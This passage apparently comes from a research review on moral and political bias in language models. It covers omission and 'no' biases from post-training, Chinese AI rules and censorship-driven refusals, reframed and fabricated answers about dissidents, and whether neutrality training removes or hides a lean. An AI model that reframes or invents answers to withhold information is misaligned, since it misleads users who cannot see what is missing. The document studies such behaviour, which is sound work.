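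*Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) links moral foundations to politics directly. The researchers gave twelve post-trained models, including GPT-5.2, answers to a moral questionnaire and told each model that the answers described its own values. The models then took the Political Compass test. The researchers compared the models' scores when the answers endorsed a value with their scores when the answers rejected it.

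| Value | Economic shift (negative = left) | Social shift (negative = libertarian) |
|---|---|---|
| Care | −5.8 | −3.7 |
| Fairness | −6.5 | −3.9 |
| Loyalty | +1.8 | +5.4 |
| Authority | +2.9 | +6.8 |
| Purity | +0.6 | +4.8 |

These are large shifts on axes that run from −10 to 10. They fit Hagendorff's argument that training a model for care and fairness also moves its politics to the left. But the shifts are measured against a model that rejects care altogether. No developer starts with such a model, so the effect of ordinary training should be much smaller.

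The models may also have been applying what they had learned about people. When Yuan and colleagues asked them to predict the answers of someone else with the same moral profile, endorsing care moved the economic score by almost the same amount, 5.9 points. The experiment shows that models have learned which politics usually go with which values. The "polite writer" explanation of the lean requires this association, but the study included no base models, so it cannot show that post-training uses it.

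### Clear and ambiguous scenarios

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) surveyed models on which actions they would take, rather than which values they hold. The survey, MoralChoice, has 687 clear scenarios and 680 ambiguous ones, each with two possible actions. In one clear scenario, a driver can wait for a pedestrian or accelerate and hit them. In an ambiguous one, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks for help ending her life. GPT-4 wrote the clear scenarios, and human annotators confirmed that one action was preferable. The researchers wrote 100 of the ambiguous scenarios and had an older OpenAI model write more in the same style.

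A model replies in words, and many different replies can express the same choice. The researchers define the action likelihood as the total probability of all replies $s$ that mean action $a$ in scenario $x$:

$$p(a\mid x)=\sum_{s\,\in\, C(a)}p(s\mid x)$$

Nobody can list every possible reply, so they estimated this number by sampling. They asked each question in three ways, telling the model to choose A or B, repeat the action it preferred, or compare the two actions. They presented the actions in both orders each way, which made six forms. They collected ten replies per form for ambiguous scenarios and five for clear ones, and used matching rules to assign each reply to an action. The average over the six forms is the marginal action likelihood.

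Some models refused to answer a few scenarios, so the researchers told them not to refuse. If a model still gave no valid reply to a form of the question, the researchers recorded a likelihood of 50%, which makes a refusal look like indecision.

### Uncertainty and inconsistency

As with political questions, an average of 50% can come from a model that is undecided in every wording or from one that is certain of opposite actions in different wordings. Entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, doesn't distinguish the two if a researcher applies it to the average. For two actions with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, it is

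$$H=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

An even split has an entropy of one bit, the highest possible value, and a 95/5 split has about 0.29 bits. With $K$ wordings, the entropy of the average $\bar p$ is the sum of two parts:

$$H(\bar p)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k)+\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_k\,\|\,\bar p)$$

The first part is the model's average uncertainty within a wording. The second part is its inconsistency, meaning how far the answers to each wording differ from the average. Scherrer and colleagues report the first part directly and subtract the second from 1 to get a consistency score. The table shows the values for two wordings, in bits.

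| Split in wording 1 | Split in wording 2 | Entropy of the average | Uncertainty | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 100/0 | 0/100 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 95/5 | 5/95 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 100/0 | 50/50 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 95/5 | 95/5 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

Most models in the survey chose the commonsense action in the clear scenarios, but several of the smallest, from OpenAI, Google and BigScience (an open research project), had high entropy in their answers. The OpenAI models were certain within each question form but changed their answers when the form or the order of the options changed. The others were undecided in every form. Rewriting the question could therefore change the OpenAI models' choices, but it would make little difference to the others.

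### Firm answers in ambiguous cases

In the ambiguous scenarios, most of the 28 models had high entropy. Seven did not, including GPT-4, Claude 1.3 and PaLM 2. Their average marginal entropy was 0.7 bits, about that of an 80/20 split. (An average can hide a good deal here. A model that is certain on 30% of the scenarios and evenly split on the rest also averages 0.7.)

Scherrer and colleagues then compared the choices of the models that were both certain and consistent. GPT-4, PaLM 2 and two Claude models agreed closely, with a correlation of at least 0.75 between each pair. None of the four correlated above 0.28 with any open model in the comparison. All four refused to help the mother end her life and chose to continue a revolution that would free many people but get others imprisoned or killed.

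The researchers suspect that training on human preferences gave these models firm preferences even in ambiguous cases. The open models had only learned to follow instructions on academic tasks. This explanation is reasonable, but the survey can't confirm it because all 28 models were already fine-tuned. The models with firm preferences were also among the largest in their families, and one of them, Google's Flan-T5 XL, had been trained only on academic tasks.

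Preference optimization can explain why the models answer firmly, because its objective can turn a small majority among raters into near-unanimity in the model. It cannot by itself explain why the models agree with each other. If each developer's training had made its model firm in an arbitrary direction, the correlations between models would be close to zero. The models must have had something in common, such as similar pretraining text or similar rules about harm. They could also share a tendency toward inaction that has little to do with the subject of the question. Refusing to help the mother and continuing a revolution already under way both fit this tendency, because both leave things as they are.

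Other studies from the period also found that models gave firm answers. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) found that in dilemmas about self-driving cars, GPT-4, Llama 2 and others broadly shared people's preferences, such as saving more lives, but might hold them more uncompromisingly. Some of these results may not be reliable. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers, and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments do not hold up.

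Firmness also varies between post-trained models from the same company, and the same model can be firm on one dilemma and divided on another. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports the answers of GPT-4o and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, to 1,000 requests for advice on each of two classic dilemmas. Asked whether to pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley, GPT-4o said yes 41.5% of the time and no 30.7%, and mostly avoided a clear answer in the remaining cases. o1-mini said yes 99.2% of the time. When the only way to save the people on the track was to push a man off a footbridge, GPT-4o never said yes and said no 89% of the time, while o1-mini said yes 40.1% of the time, said no 19.4%, and often refused to answer.

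### Saying no and doing nothing

The most direct evidence about post-training comes from Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. They tested models for omission bias, a preference for harm caused by inaction over equal harm caused by action, and for a tendency to answer "no" whatever the question. People also show omission bias.

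*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes four studies, the first of which compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the post-trained Llama 3.1 with 285 Americans. The models preferred inaction more strongly than people did and, unlike people, favored "no". Both results held when the researchers reworded the dilemmas and when they used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly.

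The models also seemed more altruistic than people, but the breakdown in 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* suggests that much of this was a preference for inaction. One question, for example, is about a hated job that helps many people. On such questions, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant changing nothing.

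In the Reddit scenarios, the researchers asked both about doing something and about not doing it. 404 Media reported that the gap between yes and no answers was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 for the four models. Reassurance could explain part of that gap, because a model that tends to tell users they did nothing wrong would answer no to both "Am I wrong to do this?" and "Am I wrong not to do this?" It is a less plausible explanation for answering no to both "Do you quit?" and "Do you stay?"

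In the last study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, Meta's chat version, and Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Dolan reports that the chat version had strong omission and yes–no biases, while the base model and Centaur did not. Maier attributes the biases to Meta's efforts to make the model behave the way the company and its users thought a good chatbot should.

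The base model's lack of bias is ambiguous by itself, because a model that answers at random would also show no bias towards "no" or towards inaction. But Centaur was fine-tuned too and did not acquire the biases, so fine-tuning in general does not seem to produce them, and the content of Meta's post-training probably matters. This evidence comes from one model family, and it would help to know whether the base model could reliably pick the right action in clear cases, such as the pedestrian one.

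Developers may have missed the problem because raters judge answers to one prompt at a time. "No" can look like a sensible answer to either "Do you stay?" or "Do you quit?", and only someone who sees both answers can tell that the advice is contradictory. Maier similarly argues that human ratings are not enough to detect such biases and that developers should test for inconsistency systematically.

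A tendency to answer no could also distort political scores, as a tendency to agree can. If most of the proposals in a questionnaire are conservative, a model that developed this tendency in post-training would appear to have moved left. The same tendency could explain why two models rejected most of the Swiss referendum proposals.

### Reversing the default

Newer models show the same pattern, mostly in milder form. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) rewrote each ambiguous MoralChoice scenario in two versions with opposite defaults. In one scenario, a driver has hit a deer, which is injured and suffering, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend waits for the driver's instruction, and the model decides whether to have the friend kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the model decides whether to stop him.

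A model that favors ending the deer's suffering should answer yes in the first version and no in the second, and one that favors keeping the deer alive should do the reverse. If a model answers no both times, whether the deer lives depends on the default, and Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias. MoralChoice could not detect it because each scenario had a single default. A model could give the same answer in all six forms and still give contradictory advice once the default changed.

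| Model | No in both versions | Yes in both versions | Same outcome in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

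These rates come from scenarios chosen to be difficult. The researchers had GPT-4.1 mini answer as five kinds of moral philosopher, including a utilitarian and a Kantian, and kept the 218 scenarios in which the answers of at least two philosophers consistently favored opposite outcomes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered no both times in 17.9% of these scenarios, but in only 8.3% of a random sample from the whole set.

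The test also can't separate the two biases that Cheung and colleagues found, one toward inaction and one toward answering "no", because doing nothing always means answering "no". Asking the question a third way, such as whether to let the friend go ahead, would separate them because doing nothing would then mean answering "yes".

The test included no base models, so it doesn't show which part of training is responsible, but it does show that chat training does not always leave a strong bias. GPT-4o had a strong bias in the earlier study but hardly any in this test. The two Llama models share a developer and generation, yet the smaller one answered no both times more than four times as often as the larger one. The larger model also did better in the Gemma and Qwen families.

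Reasoning before answering reduced the problem but did not solve it. When Lee and colleagues asked eight models to think step by step, the average rate of double "no" answers fell from 30% to 14%, while double "yes" answers rose from 6% to 14%. Asking a model to give a tentative answer and then argue against it raised double "no" answers to 40%. The researchers suggest that a model that commits to inaction too early may then reason to justify it. Post-training that teaches a model to reason before it answers might therefore weaken the bias, but they did not test this.

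### When a firm answer is justified

In clear cases, a model should be almost completely certain, because even a 95/5 split at the pedestrian crossing means accelerating one time in twenty.

Ambiguous cases are harder to judge. Scherrer and colleagues expected models to have no clear preference in these cases, and there are good reasons to see firm answers as a flaw. People disagree about assisted suicide after careful thought, and if a model always gives the same verdict, its users don't see that disagreement. Agreement between different companies' models makes this worse. Someone who checked Claude's advice against GPT-4's in 2023 would often have found that the two matched. They might have taken this as independent confirmation, even though similar training could have given both models the same preference.

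Developers can reply that high entropy in a forced choice is not modesty. When a model's answers split evenly, as in the earlier example about legalizing euthanasia, chance decides which side each person hears, whereas a consistent answer at least treats people in the same situation alike. Developers may also have good reasons to settle a contested case in one direction. Assisting a suicide, for instance, is a crime in many places and cannot be undone. A model can express doubt properly only if it is free to explain itself, as GPT-4o did when it avoided a clear verdict on the trolley problem. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* suggests that in such answers the model may be acknowledging ethical ambiguity. MoralChoice made models choose, so its entropy scores cannot show whether a model would have told users that the case was difficult.

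This defense works for firm answers that a developer chose and can explain, but it is much weaker for preferences that spread by accident from other training, as Scherrer and colleagues suspect happened here. A company may well have a policy on suicide, but the developers of the four models that would continue the revolution are unlikely to have each chosen that answer.

Even a preference for inaction has a possible defense, since many people believe that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Someone with that view could consistently refuse both to order the deer's death and to prevent it, so a double "no" is not always a mistake. Lee and colleagues accept that their measure does not imply that either action or inaction is morally better. No moral theory supports the yes–no bias, however, because "Do you quit?" and "Do you stay?" offer the same two options with the same consequences. A model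 that says no to both gives no usable advice.

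## What state-mandated value training changes in Chinese models

The Chinese state lists content that chatbots must not produce and holds companies responsible if their chatbots produce it. Chinese models can therefore show what happens when developers have to train for particular political results. But the evidence is hard to interpret because these companies also pretrain on text that the state has already shaped.

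### The rules and the test

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires services to uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve including prosperity, democracy and friendship. It also prohibits inciting subversion or separatism, harming the nation's image, undermining national unity, and promoting terrorism, ethnic hatred or obscenity.

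Other articles require companies to use lawful data sources and write clear rules for the workers who label data. If a model produces illegal content, the company has to stop it, correct the model through further training and report the case. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, the company must also carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Inspectors can demand an explanation of the training data and labelling rules, and in serious cases regulators can suspend the service.

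The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research and development that does not reach that public. This is narrower than the requirement Pan and Xu (2026) describe in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, where they write that the government must approve all Chinese models before release. A model that a company only publishes for download may fall outside the measures, although a company that also runs a chatbot in China has good reason to train one version for both.

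The measures do not define what counts as passing the security assessment. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardization, a technical document from March 2024 set a clear standard for it. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, builds on that document and came into force in November 2025. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and 01.AI helped draft it.

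| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers contain none of 31 listed risks | 1,000 questions | at least 90% |
| Model refuses questions it should refuse | 300 questions | at least 95% |
| Model refuses questions it should answer | 300 questions | at most 5% |
| A data source contains illegal or "unhealthy" material | random sample | at most 5% |

The 90% mark applies to the model's output before any filtering, so a company can't pass by putting a keyword filter around an untrained model. The standard suggests fine-tuning on safety examples, each of which a reviewer must approve.

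The questions a model should answer include some about China's system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a model that refused everything about Chinese politics would do well on the first two tests but fail the third. To pass, a model has to discuss these subjects without harming the nation's image, and the safest way to do that is to give the official account. The standard doesn't prescribe that account, but training a model to give it should make the tests easier to pass.

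Regulators also check services after launch. Pan and Xu cite official figures that 238 services completed the filing process in 2024. They also quote a report that in a 2025 enforcement campaign, the company Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and others improved their filters for politically sensitive content. The standard's English translators at Georgetown University doubt that regulators can enforce its stricter parts when companies compete so hard and update their models so often. Where the rules take effect, they can change the pretraining data, the post-training and the filters around the model, so researchers can't tell from a difference between Chinese and foreign models alone which of these caused it.

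### Refusals

Pan and Xu tested four Chinese and five American models on 145 questions about Chinese politics. The questions cover events censored on social media, cases in Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. They asked most models each question in 100 separate conversations. They counted a reply as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot".

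When the questions were in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of them, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter on average, even when refusals were excluded.

Pan and Xu examined two other explanations. The first is that Chinese training text, which reflects local culture and decades of censorship, leaves the models with less to say. If so, they should refuse much more often in Chinese than in English. All the models did refuse more in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The second is that Chinese models are less capable, or that their makers have different commercial aims. But the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, on topics that the Chinese search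 engine Baidu covers openly.

The second comparison is evidence against a general habit of refusing, but it can't rule out gaps in the training data as the cause. Censors remove text about the same topics that companies train their models to avoid, so missing data and post-training would both produce more refusals on sensitive questions. A model that has never read about a dissident is more likely to invent something than to apologize and explain that it can provide only objective information, so an apology of this kind weakly suggests post-training or a filter. However, the researchers' list of refusal phrases also includes "I do not know", so some of the refusals they counted may have reflected ignorance.

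Pan and Xu warn that their study is observational and does not establish that regulation caused the refusals. The version of ChatGLM they tested came out before the 2023 measures took effect and refused far less often than the three later Chinese models, which suggests that regulation may have played a role. But ChatGLM also has academic origins, which may explain its lower refusal rate just as well.

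### Answers in place of refusals

A model can also withhold information while appearing to answer. Pan and Xu call a response "completely inaccurate" if it leaves out the key parts of the correct answer, and they found three patterns among these responses:

- Refutation disputes the question. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, a Chinese model replied that no official information identified him as one, and added that everyone should obey the law.
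- Avoidance replaces the subject with an acceptable one. Asked about internet censorship, a model explained that the government manages the internet lawfully to keep it clean, and did not mention the blocking of foreign websites.
- Fabrication gives false information. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

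The first two are examples of reframing, and they resemble what the 2025 standard's tests would favor. The third may be an ordinary error by a model whose training data included little about Liu, as Pan and Xu acknowledge.

DeepSeek had the highest rate of completely inaccurate responses, about 22%. Baichuan and ChatGLM each had a rate of about 8%, within the 6% to 10% range of the American models. Baichuan's rate is low partly because of its refusals, which evidently do not count as inaccurate. If the 8% is a share of all its responses, about a fifth of the answers it did give were completely inaccurate.

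DeepSeek was also the only Chinese model from 2025 in the study. It refused less often than Baichuan's 2023 model but gave inaccurate answers more often, which would fit companies replacing refusals with reframed answers. Two models from different companies can't establish a trend, though, and ChatGLM rarely did either. Still, in a study that counted only refusals, a change from refusing to reframing would look like a gain in openness.

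Reframing is harder for users to notice than refusal, because users can see from a refusal that something is missing. Developers who train on a Chinese model's responses, as the Olmo 3 team did, may also find reframing harder to remove. They can find stock refusals with a simple search, but a person or another model has to read a fluent answer about Chinese history to recognize it as the official account.

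### Taking sides between countries

Pan and Xu tested only finished products, so their study can't show what post-training changed. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared base and post-trained versions of seven open models, four from Chinese companies and three from Western ones. They wrote 79 short accounts of disputes between two countries and filled in the names from 28 pairs of countries. In one account, a country's military aircraft enters the other's airspace, and the other country shoots it down.

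The model had to choose which country acted more justifiably and, in a separate prompt, which acted less justifiably. A model with a real preference for China should choose China in the first case and the other country in the second. Bladon and Bent kept the 31 scenarios in which the answers usually reversed like this and averaged the results over both orders of the country names. The scores are log-odds, so 0 means no preference and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favor. The table shows the Chinese models' scores for English prompts.

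| Model | Company | Base | Post-trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 9B | Zhipu | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

Qwen's base score corresponds to choosing China 46% of the time, and its post-trained score to 95%. Its odds of choosing China grew about 21-fold, to 18 to 1, not 18-fold as Bladon and Bent state. The other three Chinese models ended near neutral or slightly against China. GLM's starting point is doubtful because its supposed base model behaved as though it had already had some instruction training.

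The three Western models moved away from China by 0.72 to 2.04. Bladon and Bent therefore count six of the seven models as moving in the direction associated with the developer's home country or region, with Yi as the exception. If each direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur one time in eight. For a Western company, the "home" direction means only a shift against China. Post-trained Mistral, from France, disfavored France when prompted in English (−1.46) and favored it only when prompted in French (+0.45).

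Post-training can change a model's preference between countries without a state mandate, since no Chinese law made the Western models less favorable to China. The four Chinese companies also produced very different results under the same measures, so Alibaba's own choices of data and methods probably matter at least as much as the law for Qwen's score. Bladon and Bent cannot tell whether Alibaba intended Qwen's preference or produced it as a side effect of training for something else.

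The scenarios also exclude Taiwan, Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, where a state mandate should have its clearest effect. The study found a broader preference in Qwen, which was as strong on average in routine disputes over trade and airspace as in politically charged ones over sovereignty or nuclear programs. The preference was much stronger against Japan (+4.39) and the United States (+4.34) than against Indonesia (+0.78).

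Two further tests suggest that this preference is more than a memorized position on real disputes. When Bladon and Bent told Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible, its preference fell by 56% on one form of the question and by 36% on the other. When they replaced the real countries with invented ones, Qwen favored the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" most and the English-sounding "Bretherland" least. Both tests measure only Qwen's answers. To show that some internal feature carries the preference, researchers would have to find activity inside the model that correlates with pro-China answers, suppress it, and check whether the answers change.

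Qwen's preference was much weaker when it gave one or two sentences of reasoning first. Its score fell from +2.91 to +0.84, equivalent to choosing China 70% of the time, and its stated choices were split almost evenly. GLM's score also fell, from −0.10 to −2.47. The forced choice without reasoning is therefore a poor guide to how strongly these models would favor one side in a conversation. As with other questionnaires, it is also uncertain how well the forced choice measures the base models' preferences. Bladon and Bent concede that post-training may have made an existing preference measurable, though they think this is less likely for Qwen, whose base model put nearly all its probability on the two options.

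### An American moral profile

If training under Chinese rules changed a model's values in general, Chinese models should answer moral questions more like Chinese people. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Made-in China, Thinking in America* with ten Chinese and ten American models. They gave the models the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire and 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia or beating children are ever justifiable. They then compared the answers with those of Chinese and American respondents, about a thousand for the questionnaire and more than five thousand for the World Values Survey.

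The similarity between a model and a person is the correlation between their ratings, computed after rescaling each set of answers to remove any general tendency to rate high or low. It therefore depends on which items each rates above or below their own average.

All 20 models answered both the World Values Survey and the moral foundations survey more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey, their similarity to Americans exceeded their similarity to Chinese people by about 0.30, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models. Chinese and American models did not differ significantly on the moral foundations survey. Prompting in Chinese or telling a model that it was from China made its answers only slightly more like those of Chinese people.

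A few subjects account for most of the gap. The models and the American respondents rated care highly, while the Chinese respondents rated it about average. The models also found homosexuality and casual sex more acceptable than the Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment less acceptable. On homosexuality, the Chinese models were slightly further from Chinese opinion than the American models were.

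The World Values Survey result is stronger than the moral foundations result, because the moral foundations questionnaire does not distinguish Chinese from American respondents well. The average Chinese answers to it were slightly more similar to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's, so a model that copied the Chinese average would have looked slightly American. The models' lean toward American answers was much larger than that.

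### How both findings can be true

Bladon and Bent found that the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 took China's side in international disputes, while Haslett and colleagues found that the 72-billion-parameter version answered moral surveys more like an American. The results are compatible because the studies asked about different subjects. Haslett and colleagues left out questions about political regimes, for which the World Values Survey has no Chinese answers, and Bladon and Bent did not ask about divorce.

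The rules cover political subjects much more closely than personal morality. The 2025 standard lists eight kinds of content that violate "core socialist values". Most concern the state and public order, such as subversion, separatism and harm to the national image. None concerns premarital sex, respect for parents or loyalty to one's group. A model that gives the Chinese government's position on Taiwan could therefore pass even if it expresses American views on divorce.

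Some of the required training resembles Western harmlessness training, since both teach models not to demean people. The standard lists nine kinds of discrimination, including by gender, belief, age and health, and its tests cover them alongside the political risks. Haslett and colleagues suggest that harmlessness training explains the high scores for care. They also cite the large share of English text on the web and OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of GPT models as possible explanations.

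Fine-tuning can change a model's views on the topics in its training data without changing its other views as much. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the effect of fine-tuning spread much more from one opinion to another among a party's opinions than among college graduates' opinions. Support for Beijing's position on Taiwan and disapproval of casual sex may appear together in pretraining text much less often than a party's positions do. If so, training a model to support Beijing's position would do little to change its views on casual sex.

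A broad survey can also miss a large but narrow change. Suppose a model agrees with most Americans on 80 of 100 questions, and further training reverses its answers on the five questions the government cares about, which concern the Chinese state. The model would still agree with most Americans on at least 75 questions, so the survey would show almost the same moral profile.

### State media in the pretraining text

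A state can influence a model even without rules about models. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *State media control influences large language models* that governments already affect chatbots worldwide through the news they control. This is a version of the argument that models' views come from pretraining data, in which some of the text is known to come from state-controlled media.

Researchers searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset, for passages that overlap heavily with two collections of state-coordinated text: newspaper articles that follow government scripts, and text from a Communist Party study app. About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the total but about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching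 documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of them in the dataset.

Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, which had been trained on little Chinese text. They trained one version on scripted news, another on other state-controlled news about the same topics and dates, and a third on random Chinese web pages. They then gave each version standard post-training in English, asked it about China in Chinese, and recorded how often it gave a more favorable answer than the model without the extra text.

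After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favorable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had weaker effects in the same direction. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country. The effect was strongest in Chinese, but it also appeared in Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which share some written characters with Chinese.

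This is good evidence that training on state text can cause a political shift and that ordinary post-training does not necessarily remove it, but weaker evidence about the size of the shift in a real product. The 80% figure measures how often an answer was more favorable, not by how much. The new articles must also have been a large share of all the Chinese text Llama 2 had been trained on, and a model already trained on a lot of Chinese might change less.

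Waight and colleagues found similar signs in commercial American models. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions about China in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favorable to the government 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions on other subjects. The researchers then tested GPT and Claude models in the languages of 37 other countries. Answers in a country's own language tended to be more favorable to its government where the press was less free. OpenAI and Anthropic do not train their models to uphold core socialist values, so the Chinese rules for AI services can't explain these results.

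### Separating the routes

Bladon and Bent present their results as evidence against the pretraining explanation, but one of them weakly supports it. All seven base models became more favorable to China when the prompt was in Chinese, by 0.06 to 0.81. If the direction were random, all seven would shift the same way only about one time in 64. Pretraining on Chinese text that favors China would produce such a shift. The prompts could also have caused it, because Bladon and Bent had Claude translate the scenarios in the style of Xinhua, the state news agency.

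Switching the language moved Qwen's base model by 0.13, while post-training moved it by 3.06. The two studies are compatible because Waight and colleagues asked about China's leaders and political system, while Bladon and Bent asked about disputes with other countries. Pretraining text could easily shape how a model describes the Communist Party without making it favor one country in an airspace incident.

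Each route should leave a different trace:

| Route | What researchers should see | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Filter around the chatbot | Blocked answers return when researchers run the model without the service | Ernie Bot deletes some conversations after a sensitive prompt |
| Post-training | The post-trained version differs from its base model | A large shift in Qwen, little in Baichuan or Yi |
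| Pretraining text | The slant is already in the base model, is stronger in Chinese, and appears in foreign models too | The Llama 2 experiment, the GPT and Claude answers, and small shifts in base models |

Regulation can act through any of these three routes. A company may remove critical sources before pretraining, write approved answers for fine-tuning, and block any unapproved answers the model still gives. Even a slant already present in a Chinese base model could result from regulation, since the 2025 standard limits which sources a company may use.

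To isolate the effect of the rules, researchers would need models that one company built in the same way before and after the rules applied, with copies saved at each stage of training. ChatGLM's lower refusal rate is the closest evidence available, but it compares one company's early model with other companies' later ones. Researchers could also use the saved copies to tell whether supervised fine-tuning or preference optimization produced Qwen's shift, which Bladon and Bent could not determine from the two versions Alibaba released.

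## Whether even-handedness training removes a political lean or hides it

Western developers also train their models for a political result, but the result they want is neutrality. American companies have an official reason to do so as well. An executive order by President Trump says that AI models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", as Schaul (2026) reports in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*

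A model that gives balanced answers after even-handedness training may have lost its political lean, or it may have learned not to show it. The difference matters because a hidden lean can return in situations the training did not cover.

### Four kinds of balance

Suppose one user asks a model whether there should be a wealth tax, and two others ask for persuasive essays, one for the tax and one against it. Four different behaviours could pass for neutrality:

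| Behaviour | Question about the tax | Requests for the two essays | Forced choice on many political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lean | Favors neither side | Two equally good essays | Left about as often as right |
| Equal treatment | May give an opinion | Two equally good essays | May favor one side |
| Hedging | Lists arguments without committing | Caveats in both essays | May favor one side |
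| Refusal | Declines | Declines both | May favor one side if it answers at all |

A model can treat both sides of a political issue equally and still lean toward one, just as a good lawyer can argue either side of a case and still have an opinion about who should win.

A little arithmetic separates removing a lean from hiding it. Let $h$ be the share of questions on which a model takes no side, because it hedges or declines, and let $q$ be the share of its remaining answers that favor the left. The share of left-wing answers minus the share of right-wing ones is then

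$$\text{net lean}=(1-h)(2q-1)$$

Suppose a model hedges on 20% of questions ($h$) and chooses the left-wing answer on 80% of the rest ($q$). Its net lean, the share of left-wing answers minus the share of right-wing ones, is 0.48. Training could reduce this to about 0.06 either by raising $h$ to 90% or by lowering $q$ to 54%. A questionnaire scored only by net lean would show the same improvement in both cases, but the model that hedges more would still choose the left-wing answer 80% of the time when it has to commit.

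### How Anthropic and OpenAI define neutrality

According to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Claude should not volunteer political opinions, should use neutral terms, and should present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. If a user asks for the best case for a view, Claude should usually provide it, in terms the view's supporters would accept.

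Anthropic pursues even-handedness through instructions in the system prompt, the text that a model receives before every conversation, and through reinforcement learning that rewards responses fitting a list of written character traits. It has trained models on traits of this kind since early 2024. One trait is to answer so that nobody could "identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". This trait describes what a reader can detect, so a model could satisfy it either by having no lean or by concealing one. Another trait is to discuss perspectives on subjects such as abortion and gun control without taking sides, which deliberately raises $h$.

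To test the result, Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes the same kind of request from two opposing political positions, such as asking for an essay in favor of each party's healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses in three ways:

- Even-handedness asks whether the model helped both sides with similar depth, engagement and evidence.
- Opposing perspectives asks whether a response acknowledged the other side, for example with a caveat.
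- Refusals counts the requests the model declined.

Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%) and Grok 4 (96%). GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%. The comparison was not quite equal because the Claude models had a system prompt that told them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. Claude's scores therefore reflect both its training and those instructions.

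Grading even-handedness is also harder than the high scores suggest. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares the company's grader with GPT-5 and reports that their scores differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

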